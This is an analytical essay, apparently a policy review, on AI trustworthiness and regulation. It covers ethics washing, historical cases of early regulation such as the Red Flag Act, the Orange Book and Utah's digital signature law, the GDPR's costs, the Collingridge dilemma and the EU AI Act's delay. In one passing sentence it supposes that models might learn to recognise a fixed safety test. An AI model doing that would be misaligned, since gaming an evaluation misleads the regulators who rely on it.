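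The conflict with shareholders should be milder at a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, whose directors must already weigh other people's interests. The worry about complacency is harder to assess. A legislature can both impose a duty of loyalty and break up a monopoly, but companies facing both proposals would have good reason to support the weaker one. Angel accepts the criticism, and partly for that reason wants to look beyond individual companies.

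### Which harms get attention

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences on the ethics of AI. Transparency featured in 21 of the papers and accountability in 12. The review found little on social justice, the environment, inequalities of power, corporate governance or market incentives. It covered only papers containing the word "trustworthiness", so it would have missed work on pollution or labour that used other terms. Twelve of the papers considered the institutions that develop AI, so researchers have not shifted the focus of trust from institutions to the AI system itself as completely as Angel suggests.

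Companies also report little about social effects. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 developers' release reports from 0 (nothing) to 3 (full detail) on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. On average, developers' reports scored 0.77, while evaluations by outsiders scored 2.64. Only 8% of the release reports covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Outsiders can't easily report this themselves, because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms.

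Reporting on environmental impact fell from an average of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, which suggests that difficulty is not the only obstacle. One developer told the researchers that companies often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies stay silent about the environment to avoid looking bad. These remarks come from only ten interviews, but they are consistent with the decline.

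*Regulating the Risks of AI* offers a further explanation, which is that risk frameworks favour harms that are easy to measure. Analysts often define a risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. If a hiring program has a 1% chance of leaking 1,000 records, at a cost of $200 each, the expected loss is

0.01 × 1,000 × $200 = $2,000.

When a machine rejects an applicant without explanation, the applicant's humiliation has no agreed price, so it adds nothing to the total. An analyst could invent a price, but that would disguise a moral judgement as a measurement. The article also argues that risk regulators usually look for ways to fix a technology and seldom ask whether anyone should use it. It accepts that this approach may still be good enough in many cases.

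*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues that sorting systems into risk categories will miss serious harms if regulators ignore who has the power to define them. Job applicants, for instance, rarely help decide which errors in hiring software count as serious.

### What would count as ethics washing

Mehrotra and colleagues warn that compliance rules can encourage *ethics washing*, or claiming credit for ethical conduct without meaningfully changing practice. An organisation can complete every required procedure without addressing the underlying problem. Profiting from a trust measure isn't in itself ethics washing, and neither is trying to prevent harm and failing.

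The best evidence would be a gap between a company's public claims and its internal decisions, such as allocating no money to a programme it advertises, or emails in which managers agree to publish only the favourable test results. The falling scores for environmental reporting are weaker evidence, because a company that says nothing is not claiming credit. One developer's remark that companies "downplay" bias in the current political climate would be more incriminating if the same company advertised its fairness.

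An ethics review that never leads to changes is also suspicious. If one product in ten has a serious problem, the chance that 50 products in a row have none is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An ethics board that approved all 50 without asking for any changes would probably not be doing its job. The company could reply that its engineers had fixed the problems before the board met, and drafts and meeting notes would show whether that was true.

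For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom. Six described a conflict between fairness and profit, and two reported financial pressure on auditors to approve a company's compliance. The paper notes that voluntary principles had led to accusations of ethics washing, and that the EU's AI Act turns many of the same concerns into enforceable law.

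### In defence of technical tests

Rules about measurable properties are easier for regulators to enforce. An official can calculate whether a hiring program meets the four-fifths rule, and a company can dispute the calculation in court. A law against "excessive power" would need a definition, and companies would argue about it for years. Competition authorities already measure some kinds of power, such as market share, so the law could address Angel's concerns, but regulators would need evidence other than a model's test results.

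Duties on companies also depend on technical tests. A law can forbid employers to discriminate, but someone still has to test their software to find out whether it discriminates. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, favour rules about how companies manage risk, because they consider fixed barriers unrealistic for AI. An inspector would still need test results to know whether a company's risk plan works. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends regulating uses and their effects, and using technical measures sparingly as stand-ins. That approach would keep the tests without treating a good score as proof that nobody is harmed.

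Some wider effects may be outside the scope of trustworthy AI. If a translation program puts a translator out of work, the translator loses income, but customers pay less. Economists distinguish this kind of loss, which comes through prices, from harm such as pollution, because other people's gains can offset it. A developer cannot test a model for its effect on national employment, and changing the model would be an awkward way to help the translator. Unemployment insurance, retraining and taxes can help people who lose work for any reason. The translator may still have a just complaint, but the government is mainly responsible for addressing it.

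Better-designed tests could, however, detect exclusion by shared hiring models. A regulator could collect decisions from several employers and count the applicants rejected by all of them. Bommasani and colleagues were able to do this only because pymetrics gave them its records, under an agreement that let them use the data until the end of 2025.

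## Does regulating trust early repeat old mistakes?

A regulator who wanted to count the applicants rejected by every employer in a city would need a law that made employers hand over their records. Some lawyers and economists think it is too soon for most laws of this kind. They argue that governments have often regulated new technologies in ignorance and then had to live with the results for decades. Put together from several authors, the argument runs as follows:

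1. Early on, nobody can foresee what harm a technology will do.
2. Early rules therefore express distrust of the technology more than evidence about it.
3. They fix the design of the day.
4. They are hard to undo, and they favour large companies.
5. Lawmakers should therefore wait.

### The case for waiting

Two law scholars, Dickinson and Frazier (2025), make the fullest case that early AI regulation repeats old mistakes in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*. They describe a cycle of "marvel, then anxiety, then legislation", in which lawmakers who act quickly get the details wrong. National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) adds that nobody yet knows which uses of AI will prove important, so a broad restriction might block the best ones.

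Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser accept much of this in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*. They write that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. But they compare waiting for certainty to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. A government that does nothing still affects how the technology develops. Lawmakers also know more about some harms than others. Employers discriminated long before they used AI, so lawmakers could know that hiring software might discriminate before anyone used it.

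Dickinson and Frazier's main example of a rule tied to current designs is the *compute threshold*, which applies stricter duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. They expect many ordinary models to cross such thresholds as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $3 million in ten years. Better drafting can avoid this particular problem. For example, SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that they criticise, covered a newly trained model only if it crossed a compute threshold and its training cost more than $100 million.

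The claim that laws are hard to undo has more support. Companies hire staff and design products to comply with a law, and some of those people then want to keep it. Dickinson and Frazier cite California's 1975 fire-safety rule for furniture, which became in effect a national standard and spread flame-retardant chemicals that may be toxic. California didn't replace the rule's test until 2013. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* argues that laws are especially hard to undo in the EU, because its institutions have little money to spend and officials build careers by passing laws. It quotes Gabriele Mazzini, the main drafter of the AI Act, who now doubts "whether AI technology should be regulated at all".

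Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reply that people can change any rule once they know more, though they concede that rules are more likely to persist than to be revisited. The AI Act has proved less fixed than Silicon Continent feared in September 2025. Within months, the European Commission announced that it would revise the Act, and the EU has since postponed parts of it.

Large companies may also influence early rules in ways that keep out smaller rivals, according to the National Law Review article, though it doesn't measure this effect for AI. Lawmakers can exempt small companies. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

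Dickinson and Frazier would leave most problems to the courts, which already handle defective products and defamation and can adapt old principles to new facts. If legislation is necessary, they want it to include three safeguards. A *sunset clause* makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. A *sunrise clause* delays a law until a condition is met, such as the regulator employing people who can judge a safety report. A *review clause* requires a later check on whether the law worked.

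Courts learn from real cases, but only when someone knows about a harm and can prove who caused it. An applicant rejected by ten employers that use the same model probably can't do either. Lawsuits can also discourage innovation. The National Law Review article cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply after liability risk surged for polymer suppliers. The article presents this as a warning about regulation, but it is at least as much a warning about relying on liability.

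### Does distrust drive regulation?

The claim about distrust comes from Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer (2024), in *How Distrust is Driving Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the European Union*. They divide the regulation of a technology into five phases:

1. *Laissez-faire*: the technology spreads while politicians pay it little attention.
2. *Awareness*: people discuss its effects, and officials begin to apply existing rules.
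3. *Politicisation*: politicians conclude that it poses new risks and needs new rules.
4. *Regulation*: debate and lobbying determine what the rules will be.
5. *Cool-off*: the authorities apply and enforce them.

The move from awareness to politicisation matters most in this model, because very few issues return to laissez-faire afterwards. Guitton and colleagues looked for signs of distrust around that point in the histories of aviation, genetically modified organisms (GMOs), online disinformation and AI, and found them in all four.

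One account dates the politicisation of AI to 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go and Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours of offensive tweets. In October 2017, EU leaders asked the European Commission to act. The word "trust" appears 145 times in the 41 pages of the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines, and the Commission proposed the AI Act two years later.

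To show that distrust was a cause, the researchers chose a similar technology that nobody distrusted, supermarket self-checkouts. These also automate human work and spread during the 2010s. They could have raised worries about theft, staff safety and alcohol sales to minors, but shoppers accepted them, and the researchers found no attempt to politicise them in the EU.

Guitton and colleagues claim only that distrust makes politicisation more likely when other conditions are present. They compare distrust to faulty wiring, which can start a fire only if there is something to burn and is not the only cause of fires. Even this modest claim has little support. Self-checkouts may have escaped regulation because they seldom hurt anyone, which would also explain why people trust them. Guitton and colleagues do not look for a technology that people distrusted but politicians ignored, which would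 be a harder test of their claim.

The evidence of distrust is also indirect. The researchers reason that distrust was probably present because the EU wanted to "build" trust in AI. But their own definition leaves room for people who neither trust nor distrust something, and most people were probably in that position with AI in 2018. In the same documents, the EU wrote at length about the fear of falling behind the United States and China, and that fear alone could have led to a law. The timing of the GMO case also fits the argument poorly, because the EU passed its first directive in 1990 and the researchers date the distrust of American corporations to the mid-1990s.

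Distrust can also be a response to evidence. People distrusted early aeroplanes because they often crashed. In the United States, the aviation industry itself lobbied for federal rules, because without them passengers were reluctant to fly and banks were reluctant to invest. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, two years after France adopted its first air navigation law, and the American rules helped the industry grow.

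### Can a law make people trust AI?

Guitton and colleagues also consider it misguided to regulate AI in order to make it trustworthy. They argue that trust depends on so many connected factors that a law cannot adjust any one of them separately. If a law required a chatbot to explain its answers, the explanations might reassure some users and alarm others who now notice the errors, and the net effect on trust would be hard to predict.

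Tamò‐Larrieux, Guitton and colleagues (2024) take a less absolute view in *Regulating for trust*, which shares three authors with the previous paper. They identify 16 factors that affect trust in AI and examine how far regulation can influence each. They expect a law that controls which tasks AI may perform to have more effect than one that tries to make people aware of their tendency to rely on machines too much.

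Experiments suggest that a regulator's reputation affects how much people trust the companies it regulates. *Varieties of regulatory regimes and their effect on citizens’ trust in firms* (2023) reports two survey experiments with 1,195 people about a financial technology company. People trusted the company less under alternatives to traditional state regulation. But when they trusted the regulator, they trusted the company more, even if the regulator relied on the company's pledges. Rangoni, Levi-Faur and Verhoest (2026) likewise conclude in *Regulation and trust* that regulation and trust often reinforce each other.

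A law can still make AI more trustworthy without making anyone trust it more. For example, it might stop a hiring program from rejecting qualified women, even if they never hear about the change.

### The Red Flag Act

People who warn against early regulation often cite Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, or Red Flag Act, which required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road. The Act dealt with traction engines, heavy steam-powered machines that hauled loads and pulled ploughs, and its sponsors wanted to help the people who used them. Carl Benz patented his petrol car only in 1886, yet Guitton and colleagues treat the Act as a reaction to early automobiles. Kyprianou, on an Open University blog, retells the popular story that the stagecoach and railway industries feared the car and persuaded Parliament to restrict it.

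Parliament had first regulated these engines in 1861. According to Nicholson (1982), in *The Losing Battle, 1861–81*, their numbers then grew faster because they gained legal recognition and no longer faced discriminatory tolls. However, the 1861 Act also let the Home Secretary restrict engines wherever local authorities reported a danger. Agnew describes how, from 1862, the government issued more and more orders that kept engines off local roads during the day. Where an order applied, a farmer could not drive a steam plough along the road from one field to the next in daylight.

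When the Earl of Hardwicke introduced the 1865 bill in the House of Lords, he complained that such orders had "almost entirely put a stop to" a valuable machine, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The bill replaced the Home Secretary's power with fixed precautions. Three people had to attend each engine, one of them walking in front. The speed limit fell from 10 to 4 miles an hour in the country and from 5 to 2 in towns. The Earl of Carnarvon opposed the bill because he thought it removed valuable safeguards.

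Members of Parliament had little evidence about which precautions worked. One theory in the Hansard debate for April 1865 was that well-bred horses have the courage to pass an engine and low-bred ones don't. Members voted 90 to 32 that the lookout should walk *not more* than sixty yards ahead, but the final Act required *not less* than sixty. The danger was real, since the Home Secretary mentioned fatal accidents, but nobody had tested whether a person on foot reduced it.

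In 1877, Colonel Chaplin told the House of Commons that the red flag was useless and that witnesses had said it frightened horses. He also cited manufacturers' testimony that the use of engines had grown faster in the previous five years than ever before (Hansard). The manufacturers had an interest in the matter, but the Act had not driven traction engines off the roads. Parliament abolished the flag requirement in 1878 (Motor Sport, *Red Flag*, 2014) but kept the lookout.

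The Act's broad definition later caused trouble for cars. It covered vehicles moved by steam or by "any other than Animal Power", and the courts applied this to the light petrol cars that began to arrive from France and Germany in the 1890s. In January 1896, a policeman in Kent saw Walter Arnold driving a Benz at about eight miles an hour with nobody walking in front. Arnold's fines and costs came to more than £4. That November, a new Act exempted vehicles under three tons from the crew rule and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour, according to Grace's Guide.

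Historians disagree about how much the law held back British carmakers. The law made normal driving illegal, which must have discouraged buyers. But Britain had excellent steam engines and cheap coal, and its large engineering companies showed little interest in cars. In 1900, more than three years after the law changed, the motoring pioneer John Scott Montagu blamed the industry's problems on unsound finance and company boards that lacked practical motorists (Veteran Car Run). Since petrol cars had existed for only ten years when Parliament relaxed the rules, the law can't have delayed them by decades.

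This case casts doubt on two popular remedies. Drafters often use general terms to avoid tying a law to current designs, but a general term brought cars under rules for steam engines. The 1865 Act was also temporary, and Parliament kept renewing it, so a sunset clause does not guarantee that anyone will reconsider a law.

### The Orange Book

In 1983, the US Department of Defense published a standard for secure computers, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. The military wanted commercial computers that people with different security clearances could share without leaking secrets. The standard set out seven classes, from D, for minimal protection, to A1, for a design that its makers had verified mathematically. Class C2 computers required each user to log in individually and kept a record of security-related actions. From B1 upwards, they also labelled information by secrecy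 and prevented users from copying secrets into less secret files.

Government experts evaluated products without charging manufacturers, so they had no financial reason to be lenient. But an evaluation could take years, and the rating applied only to the version examined. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 received a C2 rating in 1995, when the next version was already on sale, and the rating did not cover networked computers.

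The government hoped its own purchases would create a market, and in 1987 it told federal agencies to require C2 protection within five years. Many agencies kept buying unrated computers, which were newer and often cheaper. Digital Equipment Corporation spent much of the 1980s developing a system for class A1 and cancelled it in 1990, before the first sale, partly because it expected too few customers.

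The standard was written for the shared government computers of its time and concentrated on keeping secrets. As personal computers and the internet spread, viruses and network attacks became more pressing. The United States and its allies replaced the standard in the late 1990s with the Common Criteria, under which manufacturers pay commercial laboratories to evaluate their products. This increased the number of evaluators but gave them a reason to please the manufacturers, the same conflict of interest that had weakened TRUSTe's privacy seals.

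The Orange Book supports the fear that a detailed standard will age badly, but its failure did fairly little harm. Companies could still sell unrated computers to buyers who did not require a rating, so the standard did not block the personal computer as the 1865 Act had blocked the car. Individual logins and security records also became normal in commercial systems, though customers might have demanded them anyway.

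### Utah's digital signature law

In 1995, Utah passed the first law to give digital signatures the same legal force as handwritten ones. The law specified a particular technology, *public-key cryptography*. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. A program uses the private key to compute a signature from the document. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature came from the private key and that nobody has altered the document.

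The mathematics cannot show who owns a key, so Utah created a system of licensed *certification authorities*, companies that would check people's identities and vouch for their keys. Under the law, someone who carelessly let a thief get a private key could be liable for the resulting losses, while a certification authority could limit its liability.

Hardly anyone used the system. Few companies applied for licences, and ordinary people had little reason to accept the cost and risk of looking after a private key. Online shops found it easier to let customers type a card number and click a button, while banks and card companies dealt with fraud. In 2000, Congress passed a law that stopped courts from rejecting a signature merely because it was electronic, whatever technology produced it. Utah repealed its law in 2006.

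Utah's legislators chose a sound technology. Public-key cryptography now protects most of the web, where certificates mainly identify websites. But the legislators were wrong about who would need a certificate and who would accept the liability. If they had waited five years, they would have seen how people bought things online. Still, their mistake was easy to correct because few businesses depended on the law.

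### What the GDPR cost and what it achieved

Researchers have better evidence on the effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, than on those of any of these older rules. The GDPR is an imperfect test of *early* regulation, because European countries already had data protection laws dating from the 1970s. But the EU adopted it in 2016, before companies were selling chatbots trained on much of the web.

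*Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation* (G'sell, 2025) describes three problems in applying the GDPR to such models. A developer needs a legal basis for using personal data, but it cannot ask for consent from the millions of people whose details are on the web. It must take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, but chatbots make things up. People can also ask a company to erase their data, but removing one person's influence from a trained model may require retraining it. The authorities have also disagreed about whether trained models contain personal data. Hamburg's regulator argued in July 2024 that they do not, while the EU's data protection board decided that December that some do.

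G'sell concludes that the law fits these models badly. That is true of erasure, but a rule isn't obsolete just because a new product can't easily comply with it. A complaint in Norway alleged that ChatGPT had produced text accusing a man of murdering two of his children. He has at least as much reason to want accurate data as someone whose bank records contain a mistake.

Several studies have measured the GDPR's costs. The economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps halved in the following quarters. Many of the lost apps had few users, but nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular, so fewer launches also mean fewer successes. The economists estimated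 that the law would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run, not counting the value of better privacy.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that young technology companies in the EU completed fewer investment deals and raised less money after the law took effect, relative to companies in the United States. This short-run effect does not show how many good businesses never started.

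The evidence that the law favoured large companies is mixed. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside suppliers that websites use for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Just after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers and were more likely to drop small ones, so market concentration rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained share. Overall, the number of suppliers and market concentration returned to their earlier levels within months, by the end of 2018, though an effect remained in advertising.

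Some of the costs are hard to separate from the benefits. According to Silicon Continent, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, has said that the GDPR raised the cost of data for European companies by 20% relative to American ones. Research by Mert Demirer and colleagues found the same figure, and also found that EU companies stored 26% less data than comparable American ones. That is a loss for a company that wants to train a model, but the law was meant to make companies keep less personal data. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz found that a company tracking visitors to travel websites observed 12.5% fewer of them after the law took effect, because people used their new rights to opt out. None of these studies estimated the value of the privacy gained, so they can't show whether the law's benefits outweighed its costs.

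### Social media and the price of waiting

Supporters of early AI rules usually point to social media, which governments left largely alone while it grew. Facebook had a billion monthly users by 2012. According to Guitton and colleagues, governments in the United States and the EU hesitated to regulate disinformation in those years because they feared giving someone the power to decide what was harmful, and because the platforms said they had too much content to check. Attitudes changed after Russian bots targeted Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign in 2017 and the Cambridge Analytica scandal in 2018 exposed how political actors had used targeted advertisements. The EU's Digital Services Act came fully into force in February 2024, twenty years after Facebook's launch.

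Rules that come late have to change established habits. In December 2025, Australia began requiring large platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Denmark and Malaysia had already announced plans for similar limits. To comply with such a rule, platforms have to close accounts that teenagers use to talk to their friends, and they may have to check adults' ages too. A minimum age of 16 would have been much easier to introduce in 2005, when far fewer teenagers had accounts.

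In *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, rejects this reasoning. It argues that people still disagree about whether platforms should remove more speech or less, so they could hardly have agreed twenty years ago, when they knew less. It also warns that well-meant rules have side effects, such as the loss of privacy when everyone must prove their age. These are good reasons to doubt that an early law on *content* would have worked. They are weaker objections to a narrow early rule, such as one giving researchers access to platforms' data, which could have helped settle some of the disagreements.

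Governments had already set rules for online platforms before Facebook existed. A US law of 1996 protected websites from most liability for what their users posted. An EU directive of 2000 gave hosts a more limited protection and said that they had no general duty to monitor content. Both laws made it much less risky to run a platform for billions of people, and the Digital Services Act kept the European protection. Social media is therefore also an example of early rules that lasted, and those rules helped produce the outcomes that some people regret.

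### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why governments seem to act either too soon or too late. While a technology is new, they can change it easily but don't know what to change. By the time they know, people have built businesses, skills and habits around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. This is the *Collingridge dilemma*. The Utah law shows the danger of acting without knowledge, and the ban on teenagers' accounts shows the drawbacks of acting late.

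A simple calculation makes the choice clearer. Suppose a good rule would prevent harm worth h a year. A rule written today has a probability w of being a bad one, which prevents nothing and costs c a year until lawmakers replace it with a good one after t years. If they wait n years instead, they will write a good rule, but changing the established technology will then cost an extra k. Acting now has the lower expected cost if

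w × t × (h + c) < n × h + k.

If w = 50%, h = c = 10, n = 5 and k = 0, the left side is 10t and the right side is 50, so acting now is better only if lawmakers would correct a bad rule within five years. If changing the technology later costs an extra 50 (k = 50), lawmakers can take up to ten years to correct it.

People who want to wait tend to assume that t is large, while people who want to act tend to assume that k is large. k depends on the technology. A company can retrain a hiring model in weeks, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. The case for acting early is therefore much stronger for irreversible releases.

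Lawmakers have more control over a technology early in its development, when they know less about its effects. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily correct and to look actively for mistakes, rather than wait.

### Why some early rules lasted

The record on correcting mistakes is not encouraging.

| Rule | Adopted | Correction | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Locomotives Act | 1865 | Exemption for light vehicles, 1896 | 31 |
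| California's furniture fire test | 1975 | New test, 2013 | 38 |
| EU directive on releasing GMOs | 1990 | Revised directive, 2001 | 11 |
| Utah's digital signature law | 1995 | Repeal, 2006 | 11 |

With t = 11, waiting would be better in the example unless delay added more than 60 to the cost of change. But most of these rules are well known because they caused trouble, and few people write about the early rules that worked, so we can't infer much from them about how often early rules fail.

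France's 1924 air navigation law aged well. Guitton and colleagues remark that most of it would look like common sense today. It required pilots to have licences and aircraft to be registered, and it divided liability between pilot and owner. It also required pilots to fly high enough that they could always land. That rule suits both slow biplanes and faster aircraft because it specifies the result and leaves the method open. The Red Flag Act instead required a specific method, having a person walk in front of the vehicle, and this made no sense once vehicles were lighter and had better brakes.

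The aviation industry also wanted rules because they attracted passengers and investors, whereas hardly any business in Utah needed a state-licensed signature. A trust law is therefore more likely to succeed if it covers something buyers already demand, such as the security of their records. Rules against misuse depend more on enforcement.

What a rule forbids also matters. Utah and the Orange Book left other methods legal, so people lost little by ignoring a bad choice. A law that required every AI developer to pass one particular safety test would be riskier. Models might learn to recognise the test, and developers would have to keep passing it even after better tests existed. Legislators could instead set the aim in the statute and let a regulator update the tests, provided it has the staff to do so.

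Some rules are useful even when lawmakers don't yet know which harms matter. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, does not require anyone to predict them, and lawmakers would learn from the reports where stricter rules are needed. Dickinson and Frazier value lawsuits partly because they reveal such facts. Incident reports can reveal them sooner and can cover accidents in which the victims never learn that an AI system was involved.

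## What happened to the first AI trust laws

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, hoping that safer AI would win people's trust and lead them to use more of it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws for frontier developers. All four laws are young, but their history already bears on two claims: that regulation increases adoption by building trust, and that early rules become rigid.

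### How the AI Act should create trust

In a 2020 White Paper, the European Commission called trustworthiness a "prerequisite" for the uptake of AI and said lack of trust was a main factor holding it back. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt trace how this reasoning shaped the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The idea was that if the law kept dangerous systems off the market, people would have the confidence to use the rest, and companies would sell more.

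The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It allows *high-risk* uses, such as screening job applicants, only under strict conditions. Companies that offer chatbots or image generators must make clear that people are dealing with AI or AI-made content. The Act places no special duties on spam filters. Separate rules cover general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT.

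A high-risk system must pass a *conformity assessment* before it goes on sale. The provider sets up a risk management process, checks the training data, documents the system, arranges human oversight, and tests accuracy and security. It then declares that the system meets the law and adds the CE marking, which is used on many products sold in the EU. If the provider has followed an officially recognised technical standard, the authorities presume that the system complies.

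Most providers of AI for high-risk uses assess their own systems. Outside bodies help assess only some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and certain products, such as medical devices. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the CE marking as a shortcut, supervised by regulators, that lets people rely on a system without examining it. A mark that sellers award themselves is weaker than certification by someone else, but a false declaration breaks the law, which a misleading privacy seal did not. The value of the marking therefore depends on how often the authorities check.

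### Acceptable to whom?

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt object that the Act treats acceptable risk as trustworthiness. If a benefits office uses AI to assess 100,000 valid claims and wrongly rejects 1% of them, officials may find the 1,000 errors acceptable because the old procedure made 2,000. But a claimant deciding whether to trust the office also needs to know whether it will correct a mistake, which can't be learned from the error rate.

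The objection matters most for public services. According to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), the three scholars point out that people can't avoid AI their government uses, and that they pay for it through taxes. Their review of 71 articles found that trust depends on many factors that vary between sectors, including the legitimacy of the institution and confidence in the people who design and run the system. They also criticise the Act for leaving much of the judgement about risk to developers, and suggest putting laypeople on the boards that assess risk.

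The two ideas do differ, since the people who judge a risk acceptable may not be the ones who bear it. But the Act's requirements for accuracy and human oversight still give people some reason to rely on a system. It is also unclear whether lay members would help. They might notice harms that engineers overlook, but like other outsiders, they would have trouble judging a developer's evidence.

### The EU postpones its main rules

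On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to amend the Act as part of a wider digital law package, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would start once the Commission confirmed that the necessary standards were ready, or by a final deadline for each group of systems. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, made those deadlines the fixed start dates instead. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

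| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First set of bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-made content by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
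| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse images | None | 2 December 2026 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) officially attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready, which made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The standards were due in April 2025, but by June 2026 the EU had not officially recognised any of them, according to World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind*. The article also cites a Reuters report that the Commission proposed the delay after pressure from large technology companies. Both explanations can be true, because the missing standards gave companies that disliked the rules a good argument for postponing them.

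The delay also extends an exemption to more systems. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, it can keep selling that system without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company with a finished hiring program therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes, even though many such changes would make it safer.

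Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the EU changed the dates without fixing the faults. The same standards must serve fields as different as health care and policing, and few outside bodies are qualified to assess products that fall under several laws. However, Raposo praises the ban on sexual images as a rule that fixes a specific problem.

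### Has the Act increased trust or sales?

The Act's central promise is still untested because the high-risk rules do not yet apply. Employers have not had to choose hiring programs that carry the CE marking, so nobody knows whether the marking would make employers or applicants more confident in those programs.

The growth of chatbots counts against the claim that people must trust AI before they will use it. ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users in April 2025, when the only parts of the Act in force were its bans and a duty to teach staff about AI. But many people rely on a chatbot without trusting it much, and a hospital choosing a diagnostic system may be more cautious than someone asking for a recipe.

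There is also little evidence that "trustworthy" has become a selling point for European companies. The nearest thing to a voluntary label is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) reports that more than twenty companies signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing makes it easier for a company to show regulators that it complies, so the signatures are weak evidence that customers value trustworthiness. Meta and xAI evidently did not expect to lose enough business to make signing the whole code worthwhile.

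Reports of the laws' drawbacks are easier to find. FII Institute (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology companies in which nearly 60% of developers in the EU and the United Kingdom reported delayed launches and a third said they had removed features to comply. These figures probably overstate the effect of the AI Act. British companies must follow it only if they serve the EU market, other digital laws also cause delays, and companies that dislike regulation have a reason to report serious problems. Some of the removed features may also have been harmful.

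Uncertainty adds a cost that protects nobody. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to count as high-risk, but in one study that FII Institute cites, nearly a third of European AI start-ups thought theirs did. If the Commission's estimate held for start-ups, at least half of those companies would be preparing for rules that don't apply to them. (Start-ups may cluster in fields such as health care, in which case more of them would be right.)

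*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) takes the opposite view, that regulation makes innovation possible. It cites aviation and medicines as examples, but the AI Act has not yet had the chance to help the AI industry in the same way. In 2020 the European Commission blamed slow adoption of AI on a lack of trust, but by 2026 the EU was amending the Act because of compliance costs.

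### The charge of a rigidity trap

The amendment is also the main test so far of whether early AI rules become rigid. In *A question of style?*, Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026) qualitatively compare regulation in the EU and the United States. They classify each side's "regulatory style", its habitual way of making and enforcing rules, and ask how much room it leaves for learning. They find that the EU tries to anticipate risks with one comprehensive law, which is hard to adjust later, while American states wait until a danger is clear and then pass narrower rules, such as those on deepfakes or election integrity, which other states can copy if they work.

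*EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, from the University of Exeter, describes the result in Europe as a "rigidity trap". In it, Trein says that adjusting the EU AI Act in response to evidence has proved harder than repealing parts of it. The study presents the American "leashes", a metaphor from Coglianese and Crum, as better because regulators can pull on them when needed.

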